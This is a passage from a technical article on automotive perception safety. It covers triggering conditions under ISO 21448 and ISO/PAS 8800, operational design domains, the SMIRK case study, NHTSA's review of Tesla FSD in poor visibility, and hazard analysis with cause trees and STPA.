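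Exposure, meaning how often a condition occurs, also matters. In the invented test, reducing the miss rate on umbrella images to the ordinary 2% would prevent 50 of the 250 misses. The same improvement for a condition that holds in only five images would prevent about one miss in every two tests.

The distribution of the misses over time can matter more than their rate. Suppose the car takes ten images of each umbrella carrier as it approaches, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 12% of all images. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss a pedestrian in all ten images less than once in a billion approaches. But consecutive images of one umbrella look alike. If the detector misses 12% of umbrella carriers in all ten images and never misses the rest, 12 approaches in 100 end without a detection. Burton notes that later processing may filter out sporadic errors, but consecutive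 errors are harder to detect.

The rates also don't establish what causes the misses. Rain often comes with dim light, which may account for them. ISO's definition requires a triggering condition to be an initiator, so an analyst has to compare images taken in similar light before concluding that the umbrella causes the misses. The statistical tests come later in the work.

### Where the insufficiency comes from

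The umbrella misses could have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy. The simplest is a gap in the training data. Hawkins describes a traffic sign detector that could be affected by rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it. Each of these six features has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. He requires samples of every viable combination, and his dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign. If every combination were viable, one image for each combination in each class would take more than 74,000 images. Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, which closes the gap only to the extent that the synthetic rain resembles real rain.

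A network can also rely on a spurious feature, which accompanies an object in the training images but isn't part of it. If most pedestrians in those images are on zebra crossings, the network may treat the stripes as evidence of a pedestrian. It could then detect a pedestrian on an empty crossing (a false positive) or miss a person between parked cars (a false negative). Burton lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives, and includes a better training set and plausibility checks among the countermeasures.

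Limited robustness means that small changes to the input can change the output. These input changes may be natural, such as sensor noise or drizzle. To address the resulting false negatives, Burton proposes adversarial training, in which developers train the network on deliberately disturbed images.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, sort causes into a network's "nature" and "nurture". Nurture covers biased data, insufficient training and poor labels, which developers can often improve. Nature covers properties of the architecture, such as the lack of causal reasoning, which are harder to change. An analyst who traces the umbrella misses to missing data can order more, but additional images may help little if the misses come from the architecture.

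Pavlitska and colleagues assess five limitations of neural networks: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Not all of these are weaknesses that a condition activates. A rapidly changing scene can expose a lack of efficiency, and the network may then produce the right list of objects too late. But no scene activates a lack of explainability, which Pavlitska and colleagues call "not directly hazardous". This lack instead makes the other weaknesses harder to find.

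One analysis rates the risk from an unseen object that causes the network to fail as "high". The rating combines a high impact with a medium feasibility, both of which are judgements not based on measured error rates. It helps a team decide what to investigate first, but the team needs error rates to call a particular object a triggering condition.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends the two older standards to the AI elements of a vehicle. ISO published it in December 2024 and marked it for revision in February 2026. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI system narrowly, as an item or element that uses one or more AI models.

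The ISO specification addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. For output insufficiencies, it extends the concepts of ISO 21448 and proposes a model of what causes functional insufficiencies. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. The specification also covers components outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to another component without a camera, a learned estimator of how much charge a battery holds.

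UL, a testing and certification company, gives an example of the causal model. An insufficient specification leaves a class of animal out of the training data, and the detector then misses or misclassifies such an animal on the road. UL names the animal's presence as the triggering condition, so the failure in this example does not also require bad weather or an unusual viewing angle.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must refine the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers allocate to the AI system. According to Hawkins, every refined requirement must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or the possible influencing factors or root causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A known triggering condition can therefore be the reason for a requirement. The developers must also report any part of the input space in which the AI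 system does not meet its requirements, so that the vehicle's designers can respond, perhaps by lowering the vehicle's speed or adding a second sensor.

Hawkins applies this to stop signs. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. From this and the vehicle's braking performance, he derives a requirement to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. He then requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across all the listed levels of rain, fog, glare and so on. This score combines how many objects a detector finds, how few false ones it reports and how well it places its boxes.

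In tests with artificial haze, the chosen network met its required combined score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This result is more precise than the word "fog" because it gives the haze level above which the detector starts to fall below its requirement. However, a combined score can hide a trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and Hawkins cautions that users must understand how the score weights its three parts.

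His example also requires someone to supply the permissible number of missed signs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. The framework disputes this assumption for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Without such an error rate, nobody can judge whether 12% under umbrellas is too high.

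### Shift, outliers, corner cases and attacks

Machine-learning research has several terms close to "triggering condition", and a condition can fit more than one of them.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in operation. It is a property of a whole population of inputs, so a single scene cannot be a shift. Hawkins's detector is for British roads, but its images were taken in Germany with a different camera. He removes the signs that do not apply in Britain and argues that the two cameras are comparable. Burton puts shift at the first step of his chain, as a possible cause of insufficiencies, two steps before the triggering condition.

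A shift can raise the overall error rate even if no triggering condition changes. In the invented test, 5% of the images showed umbrellas in rain, and the overall error rate was 2.5%. In a wetter city where that share is 15%, the detector still misses 12% of pedestrians with umbrellas and 2% of the others, but the overall rate rises to 3.5%. The composition of a test set has the same effect, and the measured rate would be 7% if half the images showed umbrellas in rain. Burton warns that any measured failure rate depends on how often triggering conditions occur, which nobody knows exactly.

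An **out-of-distribution input** is a single input unlike the training data, such as the animal in UL's example. An annex to the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 covers such inputs and distributional shift under separate headings. An unfamiliar input need not cause an error. A network may detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume even if its training data contained none. It may also fail on glare that appears in thousands of its training images, so a monitor that reports only unfamiliar inputs would miss that triggering condition.

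**Corner cases** are unusual situations or combinations, and engineers often choose them by judgement. Hawkins adds test images that experts expect to be hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. These are good candidates for a list of potential triggering conditions. But what is hard for a person is not necessarily hard for a network, and common conditions, such as low sun on a winter afternoon, can also be triggering conditions.

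An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network err. Altering pixels inside the computer creates no condition on the road, so it reveals a lack of robustness but is not a scenario-level triggering condition. An attacker can also print a pattern and attach it to a real object, which makes the pattern part of the scene.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Suppose a football fan puts a club sticker on a stop sign, and the detector no longer recognises the sign. An attacker who has studied the detector then puts an identical sticker on an identical sign, hoping to cause a crash. The network receives the same kind of image and fails for the same reason, so the two cases are the same in Burton's causal model.

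The standards distinguish the fan's sticker from the attacker's by the intent to attack the system. ISO 21448 leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, so the fan's sticker is a triggering condition and the attacker's is a security threat. ISO 21448's exclusion of deliberate abuse does not apply to either sticker, because neither person is using the car. A sticker from a protester who adds a word below "STOP" fits better with the fan's, because the protester acts deliberately but does not intend to deceive a detector.

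The division makes some sense, because the two risks need different estimates. A team can count the signs with stickers along a sample of roads and estimate how often a car meets one. An attacker chooses the junction and, if skilled, the most damaging pattern, so a count of past stickers is a poor guide. Security analysts therefore estimate how feasible the attack is. Pavlitska and colleagues consider a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. They rate the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically close, and the risk as high.

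They also include misclassification from crafted inputs in their safety analysis, so the same weakness appears in both analyses. This is sensible, since a more robust network could resist both the fan's sticker and the attacker's. Their choice of ISO 26262 for the safety analysis is less convincing. ISO 21448 is a more natural basis, because a network that misreads a sticker is running as its developers built it. A team does well to list the sticker in both analyses, because after a crash the team may never learn who put it there.

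### After retraining

If the detector misses pedestrians with umbrellas, developers can add several thousand images of such pedestrians and retrain it. Suppose this lowers the error rate for umbrellas in rain from 12% to 3%, close enough to the ordinary rate that the team takes the condition off its list. Because training adjusts the parameters jointly, the new network may also have learned to treat any round canopy as a sign of a pedestrian. If it then reports people under the open parasols of an empty café and the car brakes for them, parasols have become a triggering condition that the old version did not have.

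Burton gives a general reason to expect such trade-offs. A model can overfit the training data in some parts of the ODD and underfit it in others, so developers have to balance the two. They may also accept more false positives to reduce false negatives.

A learned component's triggering conditions can change even without new training data. Hawkins describes training many different candidate networks and then selecting one for its balance of false positives and false negatives. Two candidates with equal scores may fail on different images. A list of triggering conditions therefore applies only to one trained version, and for the next version every entry is again only a potential triggering condition. To find out what has changed, developers have to run both versions on the same images, including images of conditions that the old version handled correctly.

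ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on retraining, renewed validation, approval and deployment. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it requires developers to have any modified AI system approved again before it returns to operation. A system that keeps learning while it drives would change between approvals, and *What's Really Different with AI?* treats systems that learn without supervision during operation as an additional category of challenges.

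## Triggering conditions and the operational design domain

Developers who cannot train a weakness out of a detector can instead narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that the function is not used in the conditions that expose the weakness. Whether this removes the risk depends on how precisely they can describe those conditions and whether the car's software detects them when they arise.

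### Writing down an ODD

Engineers write an ODD as a list of attributes, each with a permitted range or set of values. BSI published a taxonomy of attributes in 2020 as PAS 1883, and ISO later issued an international standard, ISO 34503. Both use three main groups: scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other road users and the car's own motion). ASAM's OpenODD project concerns a machine-readable format, so that a program can compare a test scenario or a recorded drive with the ODD.

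For an emergency-braking function like the one in the invented collision, a short specification with invented values could look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Paved urban and rural roads, no motorways |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daytime, sun above the horizon |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | None or light, up to 2.5 mm per hour |
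| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 200 m |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the car | Up to 60 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians |

A situation is inside the ODD only if every attribute is within its range. If the ODD limits speed to 60 km/h, driving at 70 km/h is outside it even on a dry road at noon. The limit on one attribute can also depend on another. For example, the maximum speed might be 60 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h in rain.

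No list covers every attribute, and this one has no entry for water on the road. The team has to state whether an unlisted attribute may take any value. If it may, a flooded street is inside the ODD. If everything unlisted is outside the ODD, the function could hardly ever operate, because every road has some feature that isn't on the list.

### Handling, excluding or recognising a condition

Low sun behind a pedestrian is inside this ODD because the sun is above the horizon. The function therefore has to handle this condition, and the developers may have to improve the function.

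They could instead permit operation only when the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon. This is a functional restriction, one of the remedies in ISO 21448 (clause 8.3.3). The detector still performs just as poorly in glare, but the function no longer operates when the sun is below that angle.

Excluding a triggering condition from the operational design domain suits some functions better than others. If software is driving the car, keeping it switched off in low sun avoids both its missed pedestrians and its false braking. But an automatic emergency brake is a backup for a human driver. If it misses 12% of pedestrians in low sun, switching it off raises that figure to 100%. Switching it off then makes sense only if false braking in low sun is more dangerous than missing the other 88%.

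A condition outside the ODD can also arise while the function is running. The specification requires 200 metres of visibility, but a car can pass from clear air into a fog bank within seconds. The system has to recognise the boundary early enough to slow down, stop or hand over to the driver. Every functional restriction adds another such boundary. For example, if the function is not allowed to operate in low sun, a car that sets out at noon may still be on the road when the sun gets low.

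### A reflection on a wet road

An ODD describes the surroundings, but a triggering condition also depends on where the car and the object are and on what a particular detector cannot do, so the two rarely match.

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians when a wet road reflects the sun into the camera. If the camera is at height *h* and the sun is ahead at an angle *e* above the horizon, the reflection comes from a patch of road *h* / tan *e* in front of the camera. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a sun 5 degrees up, that is 16 metres. The patch moves with the car, and on a rough surface it spreads into a long streak that can hide a pedestrian's legs in many consecutive images. With the sun at 20 degrees, the patch is less than 4 metres away and probably below the camera's view.

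The ODD entries "light rain" and "daytime" include this situation, but they also include thousands of hours of driving in which the reflection never occurs. Excluding rain would not solve the problem, because the road stays wet when the sun comes out after a shower. The developers would have to exclude wet roads, for which the specification has no attribute. Even that exclusion would be too broad. If two identical cars drive in opposite directions on the same wet street, only the one heading towards the sun encounters the reflection, although every attribute in the table has the same value for both.

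Other triggering conditions correspond to no usable limit at all. A manufacturer cannot specify an ODD without pale coats.

### Refining the input space

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this mismatch by having developers refine the learned component's input space. Hawkins gives the example of a traffic sign detector. He starts with an ODD in the ISO 34503 format and adds detail in steps, based on which features of the surroundings affect the network's output. The description of the raw images also becomes more detailed as the designers choose the camera.

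The list he arrives at is still coarse. Rain and fog each have four levels from none to high, ambient light is normal, bright or dark, and glare is either absent or at 0, 30 or 60 degrees. The wet-road reflection would first appear in the test results as a cluster of unexplained failures at one glare angle, some without rain. An engineer who looked through the images might notice the shining road and add a "road surface" feature with the levels dry, damp and wet. The team could then collect and test images for each level separately and write a limit into the ODD. But the new feature would triple the number of combinations from 1,728 to 5,184, so adding such features is practical only where developers have evidence of a problem.

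Refinement can also replace a word with a number. Hawkins wants the network to be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. In his tests, the network reached its limit at a haze level of 0.5, but that number is only an image filter setting. Before putting it in an ODD, the team has to establish what visibility in metres it corresponds to and whether real fog affects the network in the same way.

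ISO/PAS 8800 requires an input space refined enough to start the AI safety lifecycle, and Hawkins expects later design, testing and safety analysis to refine it further. This leaves open when the description is detailed enough to stop refining. It also means developers can state a condition only after someone has found it.

### Whether exclusion removes the risk

It is tempting to argue that once developers exclude a condition, its risk is gone. The argument needs four premises:

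1. The developers can describe the condition.
2. The car can detect it at run time.
3. The car detects it early enough.
4. Leaving the ODD is itself safe.

Developers can exclude a set of failures from the ODD without describing it exactly, which partly answers the objection to the first premise that a network may fail on images no phrase describes. They can make the exclusion too broad and accept that the function will often be off when it would have worked. For example, excluding all driving with the sun below 10 degrees covers most of the reflections described above without mentioning wet roads. This works well for light, weather and road types, which a manufacturer can choose to avoid. It doesn't work for umbrellas and pale coats, because a manufacturer can't choose which people a car will meet, so developers have to deal with those conditions inside the ODD.

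Detection at run time is difficult because the condition often impairs the sensor that has to recognise it. A camera that cannot detect a pedestrian in fog may not detect the fog either, if it looks like a pale sky. Still, it is usually easier to recognise that an image is washed out than to find a person in it. Hawkins describes software that rejects images with too little light or too much noise before they reach the network, and a rejection can put the whole vehicle into a safe state. Some conditions can be detected without a camera. A car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, but it cannot find a wet patch of road this way. Any monitor also makes mistakes. If the sun is low for 1% of driving time and the monitor misses a tenth of that, the function still operates in low sun for 0.1% of driving time. A more sensitive monitor would reduce this share,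 but it would also switch the function off more often when the sun is not low.

The third premise depends on distance. Suppose an automated car travels at 100 km/h towards fog in which its camera can detect obstacles only 40 metres away. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 78 metres to stop. To stop within 40 metres, it must enter the fog at no more than about 69 km/h. Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 100 metres, so the software has to recognise the fog more than 100 metres before the car reaches it.

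Developers can gain time by setting the limit well short of the point where the detector fails, so that dusk or slowly thickening fog crosses the limit while the detector still works. This margin helps little against spray from a lorry or low sun at a tunnel exit, which can make a camera useless within a second. The function has to be able to handle such sudden conditions rather than rely on excluding them from the operational design domain.

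Even a timely exit can be dangerous, because the driver who receives control may be looking at a phone, and a car that stops in its lane in fog may be hit from behind. A system can reduce this danger by exiting in stages. It can slow down and increase the distance to the car ahead, warn the driver while it continues to brake for obstacles, and pull over if there is somewhere to stop. The developers then have to show that the impaired detector is good enough for these manoeuvres, which take place in the condition that the operational design domain excludes.

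Small gaps in the four premises compound. Suppose the description covers 95% of the failures, the monitor recognises 90% of those cases, 90% of these recognitions are early enough, and 98% of the resulting exits are safe. These shares multiply to about 75%, so about a quarter of the original risk remains, before counting any accidents that unnecessary exits cause.

### SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking function that Swedish researchers built for a driving simulator and published in 2022, together with its data and safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a deliberately narrow ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h through open green fields, on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and no other traffic. The day is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant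 speed below 15 km/h.

The function runs in stages:

1. A radar reports an object, and software calculates the time to a collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, a small detection network, YOLOv5s, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image is unfamiliar.
4. A set of rules removes physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
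5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learned from the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the software rejects the detection and treats the object as an anomaly from then on. The team switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

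This check can only prevent braking. It runs only on images in which the detector has found someone, so it cannot help a pedestrian whom the detector misses in glare. SMIRK also has no display to warn the driver. The design follows from the team's hazard analysis, which rated drivers as well able to brake for a pedestrian the system misses but hardly able to counteract needless braking.

For the final test of the detector, a separate group of engineers used 208,884 simulated images that had played no part in training:

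| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, up to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, up to 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, up to 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check rejected every cube and pyramid in these images and brought the false positives below the limit, but it also added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to brake. The last row also depends on the test report's lenient limit, which allows two or more misses in 3% of runs, while the team's written requirement allows them in only 1%. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the check it meets only the looser one.

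About 92% of the additional misses were images of men. The only man in the test images was a road worker, while the men in the training images wore casual or business clothes. The check probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar. But SMIRK's ODD includes road workers, so the check rejected a person inside the ODD. It could also accept an image from outside the ODD if the image looked familiar enough.

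The team then tested the complete function in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It started braking at the first possible moment in every one, but two still ended in a collision. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The detector worked correctly, but the car had too little distance left and barely slowed before the impact. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes in place of pedestrians, the car never braked. The scenarios varied speeds, positions and appearances but not the weather, so they provide no evidence that SMIRK would recognise dusk or rain.

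### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. To compensate, Tesla added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver. FSD's safety in poor visibility therefore depends on the second, third and fourth premises.

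NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 based on four crash reports. By the time it closed the first phase on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and reports that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

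Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. A crash rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes alone, and the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

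On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first phase and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second phase. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents, and focuses on whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver with enough time to respond.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which requires the company to state which visibility conditions reduce FSD's abilities. Tesla must also list separately the conditions that the system recognises while staying engaged, those that it recognises and responds to by handing over to the driver, and those that it cannot recognise. The first group is inside the ODD, and the second is outside it, beyond a boundary that the system can detect. Excluding the third group from the ODD on paper gives no protection, because the system cannot recognise those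 conditions when it meets them.

For the handovers, Tesla must provide the time from an obstruction coming into view to its recognition, from recognition to the decision whether to disengage, from detection to the first alert, and from the alert to disengagement. NHTSA could use these figures to check the third premise directly. NHTSA also wants the detection and classification distances in fog, smoke and glare compared with those in clear conditions, and counts of the degradation detector's correct and incorrect results.

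The fourth premise depends on the driver. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked Tesla why and requested any studies of the effect on drivers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that on 13 October 2026 a Tesla entered a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, and if so, he would not have seen a yellow on-screen alert. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

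It is also unclear which conditions Tesla places outside the ODD. The information request cites a statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and a company post stating that it can drive in a whiteout. If these statements describe the ODD, then glare, fog and dust are inside it and FSD has to handle them. If Tesla relies on the driver to take over in these conditions, they are outside the ODD, and the driver needs to know that. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether such statements match the system's capabilities.

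Tesla has also tried to make its system work in glare. In an April 2025 earnings call, it described a method of "direct photon-counting" that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has requested the test results. Even if the claim is right, it concerns only glare, and the system would still need another way to handle fog and dust.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis, a phase that can end with or without a recall.

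## Deriving triggering conditions from a hazard analysis

Analysts can find triggering conditions with a deductive, or top-down, search. They start with a hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as not braking for a pedestrian, and work out which wrong perception outputs could cause it. They then look for conditions that could cause those outputs.

In an inductive search, the analyst instead starts from a condition, such as low sun, and works out its possible effects. The detector may miss a pedestrian, a traffic light or a lane marking, and the car may then fail to brake, run a red light or leave its lane.

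An inductive search can reveal hazardous behaviour that nobody had thought of, but only for triggering conditions already on the list. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, a German study of a deductive method, point out that ISO 21448 mainly outlines the inductive search, which does little to find new conditions. A deductive search can find new conditions but misses any that lead to a behaviour the analysts forgot.

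ISO 21448 suggests many methods for identifying triggering conditions, from the analysis of requirements and boundary values to lessons from the field. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies several of them to software that plans a car's path. Wan's master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), still finds no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Two of the standard's methods, cause tree analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), suit a search that starts from a hazard. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* calls STPA exploratory rather than deductive, but Graubohm's team uses it deductively.

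### A cause tree for missing braking

In cause tree analysis, the analyst writes the hazardous behaviour at the top of a diagram and adds its possible direct causes underneath, then the causes of those causes. Some causes are each sufficient ("or"), while others have an effect only in combination ("and"). For a car with a single forward camera, part of an invented tree could look like this:

- The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path, because
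  - the object list lacks her for too long, because
    - the sun is low behind her **and** the camera cannot handle the contrast, **or**
    - she carries an umbrella **and** the training images contained too few umbrellas; **or**
  - she is on the list but the software predicts that she will stay on the kerb, because she steps out without warning **and** the software assumes that people who stand still will go on standing; **or**
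  - the software requests braking but a broken wire stops the request.

The broken wire is a fault, so ISO 26262 covers that branch. Each of the other branches ends in a triggering condition and the functional insufficiency it activates. The pedestrian who steps out suddenly is a potential triggering condition for the prediction software, and an analyst who thought only about what cameras detect poorly might have overlooked her.

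If a radar is added that can also start the braking, a pedestrian goes undetected only when both the camera and the radar miss her, so the analysis joins the two misses with an "and". Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian in 2% of approaches and the radar in 5%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss her in 0.1% of approaches. But a parked lorry beside her may half hide her from the camera while its strong reflection masks her on the radar. If 1% of approaches are like this and both sensors miss her in half of them, this condition alone causes both to miss her in 0.5% of all approaches, five times the figure for independent misses. Analysts therefore have to look for conditions that affect several branches at once.

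*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) argues that fault trees and Bayesian networks have difficulty with such interrelated conditions in perception. It proposes trees based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the road is wet" can be true to a degree. This suits rain and glare better than a yes or no, but someone still has to choose the degrees. In *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, Zeller addresses the division between the two standards by putting failures and functional insufficiencies in the same tree. The analysis in the example would then keep both the broken wire and the low sun.

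### The same hazard in STPA

Nancy Leveson developed STPA, a four-step method, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for complex systems that depend heavily on software. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that the method accounts for accidents in which components interact unsafely even though none has failed.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the car comes too close to a pedestrian. The analysts have to take the hazards from an earlier analysis because STPA does not find them, a point that Graubohm's team says many publications get wrong.

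The second step is to model the control structure, which shows what each part of the system controls and what information it uses to do so. In a simple version, planning software sends a path to a motion controller, which sends commands to the brakes and steering. The brakes and steering change the car's motion, and the sensors and perception software report the car's new situation to the planning software.

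In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. They go through each command in the model and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe, which *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists. The examples are for the brake command:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller sends no brake command with a pedestrian in the lane |
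| Given | The controller brakes hard for a shadow with another car close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of sequence | The command comes when the car can no longer stop in time |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still ahead |

The last row is easy to miss in a cause tree headed "the car does not brake", because in this case the car brakes at first. This could happen if the detector finds the pedestrian at 40 metres but loses her at 15. The case also has different triggering conditions, such as a pedestrian so close that only part of her body is in the camera's view.

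In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe why an unsafe control action could occur and how it leads to the hazard. For example, the controller sends no brake command because the perception software reports an empty road, and the car hits the pedestrian. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), such a scenario may lead engineers to revise a controller or add another.

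### A fifth step for triggering conditions

The loss scenario above does not explain why the perception software reports an empty road, and STPA does not require an explanation. Graubohm, Loba, Nolte and Maurer found STPA's instructions for its fourth step too vague to produce a list of triggering conditions, so they added a fifth step in which analysts describe the triggering conditions behind each loss scenario.

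They tried this on a vehicle at level 4, which drives without a human driver inside its ODD, with the option of remote control. They chose one hazard, that the vehicle comes closer to pedestrians than an appropriate minimum distance. Their analysis went as follows:

1. They described two hazardous behaviours that could lead to the hazard. The vehicle does not brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane, or it changes direction and leaves its lane towards a pedestrian nearby.
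2. They modelled the control structure in terms of processes, sensors, controllers and actuators.
3. They found 14 unsafe control actions and analysed 12. The other two involved human errors in remote control.
4. They wrote 103 loss scenarios. Where the vehicle fails to brake, they distinguished a pedestrian who has been in the lane for some time from one who suddenly enters it.
5. They discarded 48 scenarios, mainly those that involved failures of control units or communication networks, and linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions.

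One of their unsafe control actions is that the motion controller gives no brake command. In one loss scenario, this happens because the vehicle estimates its own motion badly. In another example, the vehicle reacts too late because perception gives it wrong information, and the team names low sun as a possible triggering condition. To link low sun to the wrong information, they record a functional insufficiency, which is that the sun can blind the sensors and the perception system may not be robust enough against this.

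Graubohm and colleagues depart from other uses of STPA mainly in the first step, where they define hazardous behaviour as a concrete action of the vehicle that an outsider can perceive as motion and that leads to at least one hazard. A worked example in ISO 21448 instead treats unsafe control actions as hazardous behaviour. Under their definition, a missing brake command is an error between two components, and the hazardous behaviour is that the vehicle keeps moving. They consider the list of behaviours critical because if the team forgets one, it will probably also miss the unsafe control actions and triggering conditions behind it.

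The team limited itself to 18 triggering conditions that covered the main dimensions, so the number does not show how many the method can find. It grouped wet weather and dirt into rainfall, wet roads, dirty roads and a dirty vehicle, whereas the standard's list separates rain, sleet, hail, fog and several kinds of snow. A finer division would have given a longer list from the same analysis. All 18 remain potential triggering conditions because the team derived them on paper and did not test them on a vehicle.

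Some conditions connect to more than 40 of the 55 loss scenarios, and some scenarios have as many as 14 possible conditions. This overlap is understandable, because glare, for example, can disturb perception whichever command later goes wrong, but it means the detailed work on loss scenarios only slightly narrows the search for conditions.

Zhu and colleagues criticised STPA for giving so little guidance that analysts brainstorm at random. Graubohm's team agrees that guidance is lacking but argues that the search is more purposeful than brainstorming, because analysts look for causes of a specific unsafe action and depend less on individual experience. This is plausible, but the team did not compare its list of triggering conditions with one that experts drew up without STPA. It also leaves open how to check that an STPA is thorough and whether the method scales beyond one hazard.

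### How long a detector may miss a pedestrian

A loss scenario such as "the detector misses the pedestrian" does not specify how bad the miss has to be. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The software examines ten images a second, starts braking 20 metres away if it sees her, and brakes at 8 m/s². Ignoring other delays, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. If the detector misses her just when the braking should begin, the results are:

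| Consecutive images missed | Distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 m | Stops 7.9 m before her |
| 1 | 18.6 m | Stops 6.6 m before her |
| 5 | 13.1 m | Stops 1.0 m before her |
| 6 | 11.7 m | Hits her at 9 km/h |
| 10 (one second) | 6.1 m | Hits her at 35 km/h |

One missed image uses up 1.4 metres, which is within the car's margin. A miss lasting one second requires 13.9 metres, which exceeds the margin. The threshold in this case is six images.

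Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), derives such thresholds systematically. It builds on the error sequences of their STEAM model. Analysts first model the vehicle in a specific scenario, without its perception software, and interrupt its braking for various periods. This shows which interruptions lead to a crash and at what speed. They then work backwards through the software, one component at a time, to find which errors at each component's input would produce the dangerous output.

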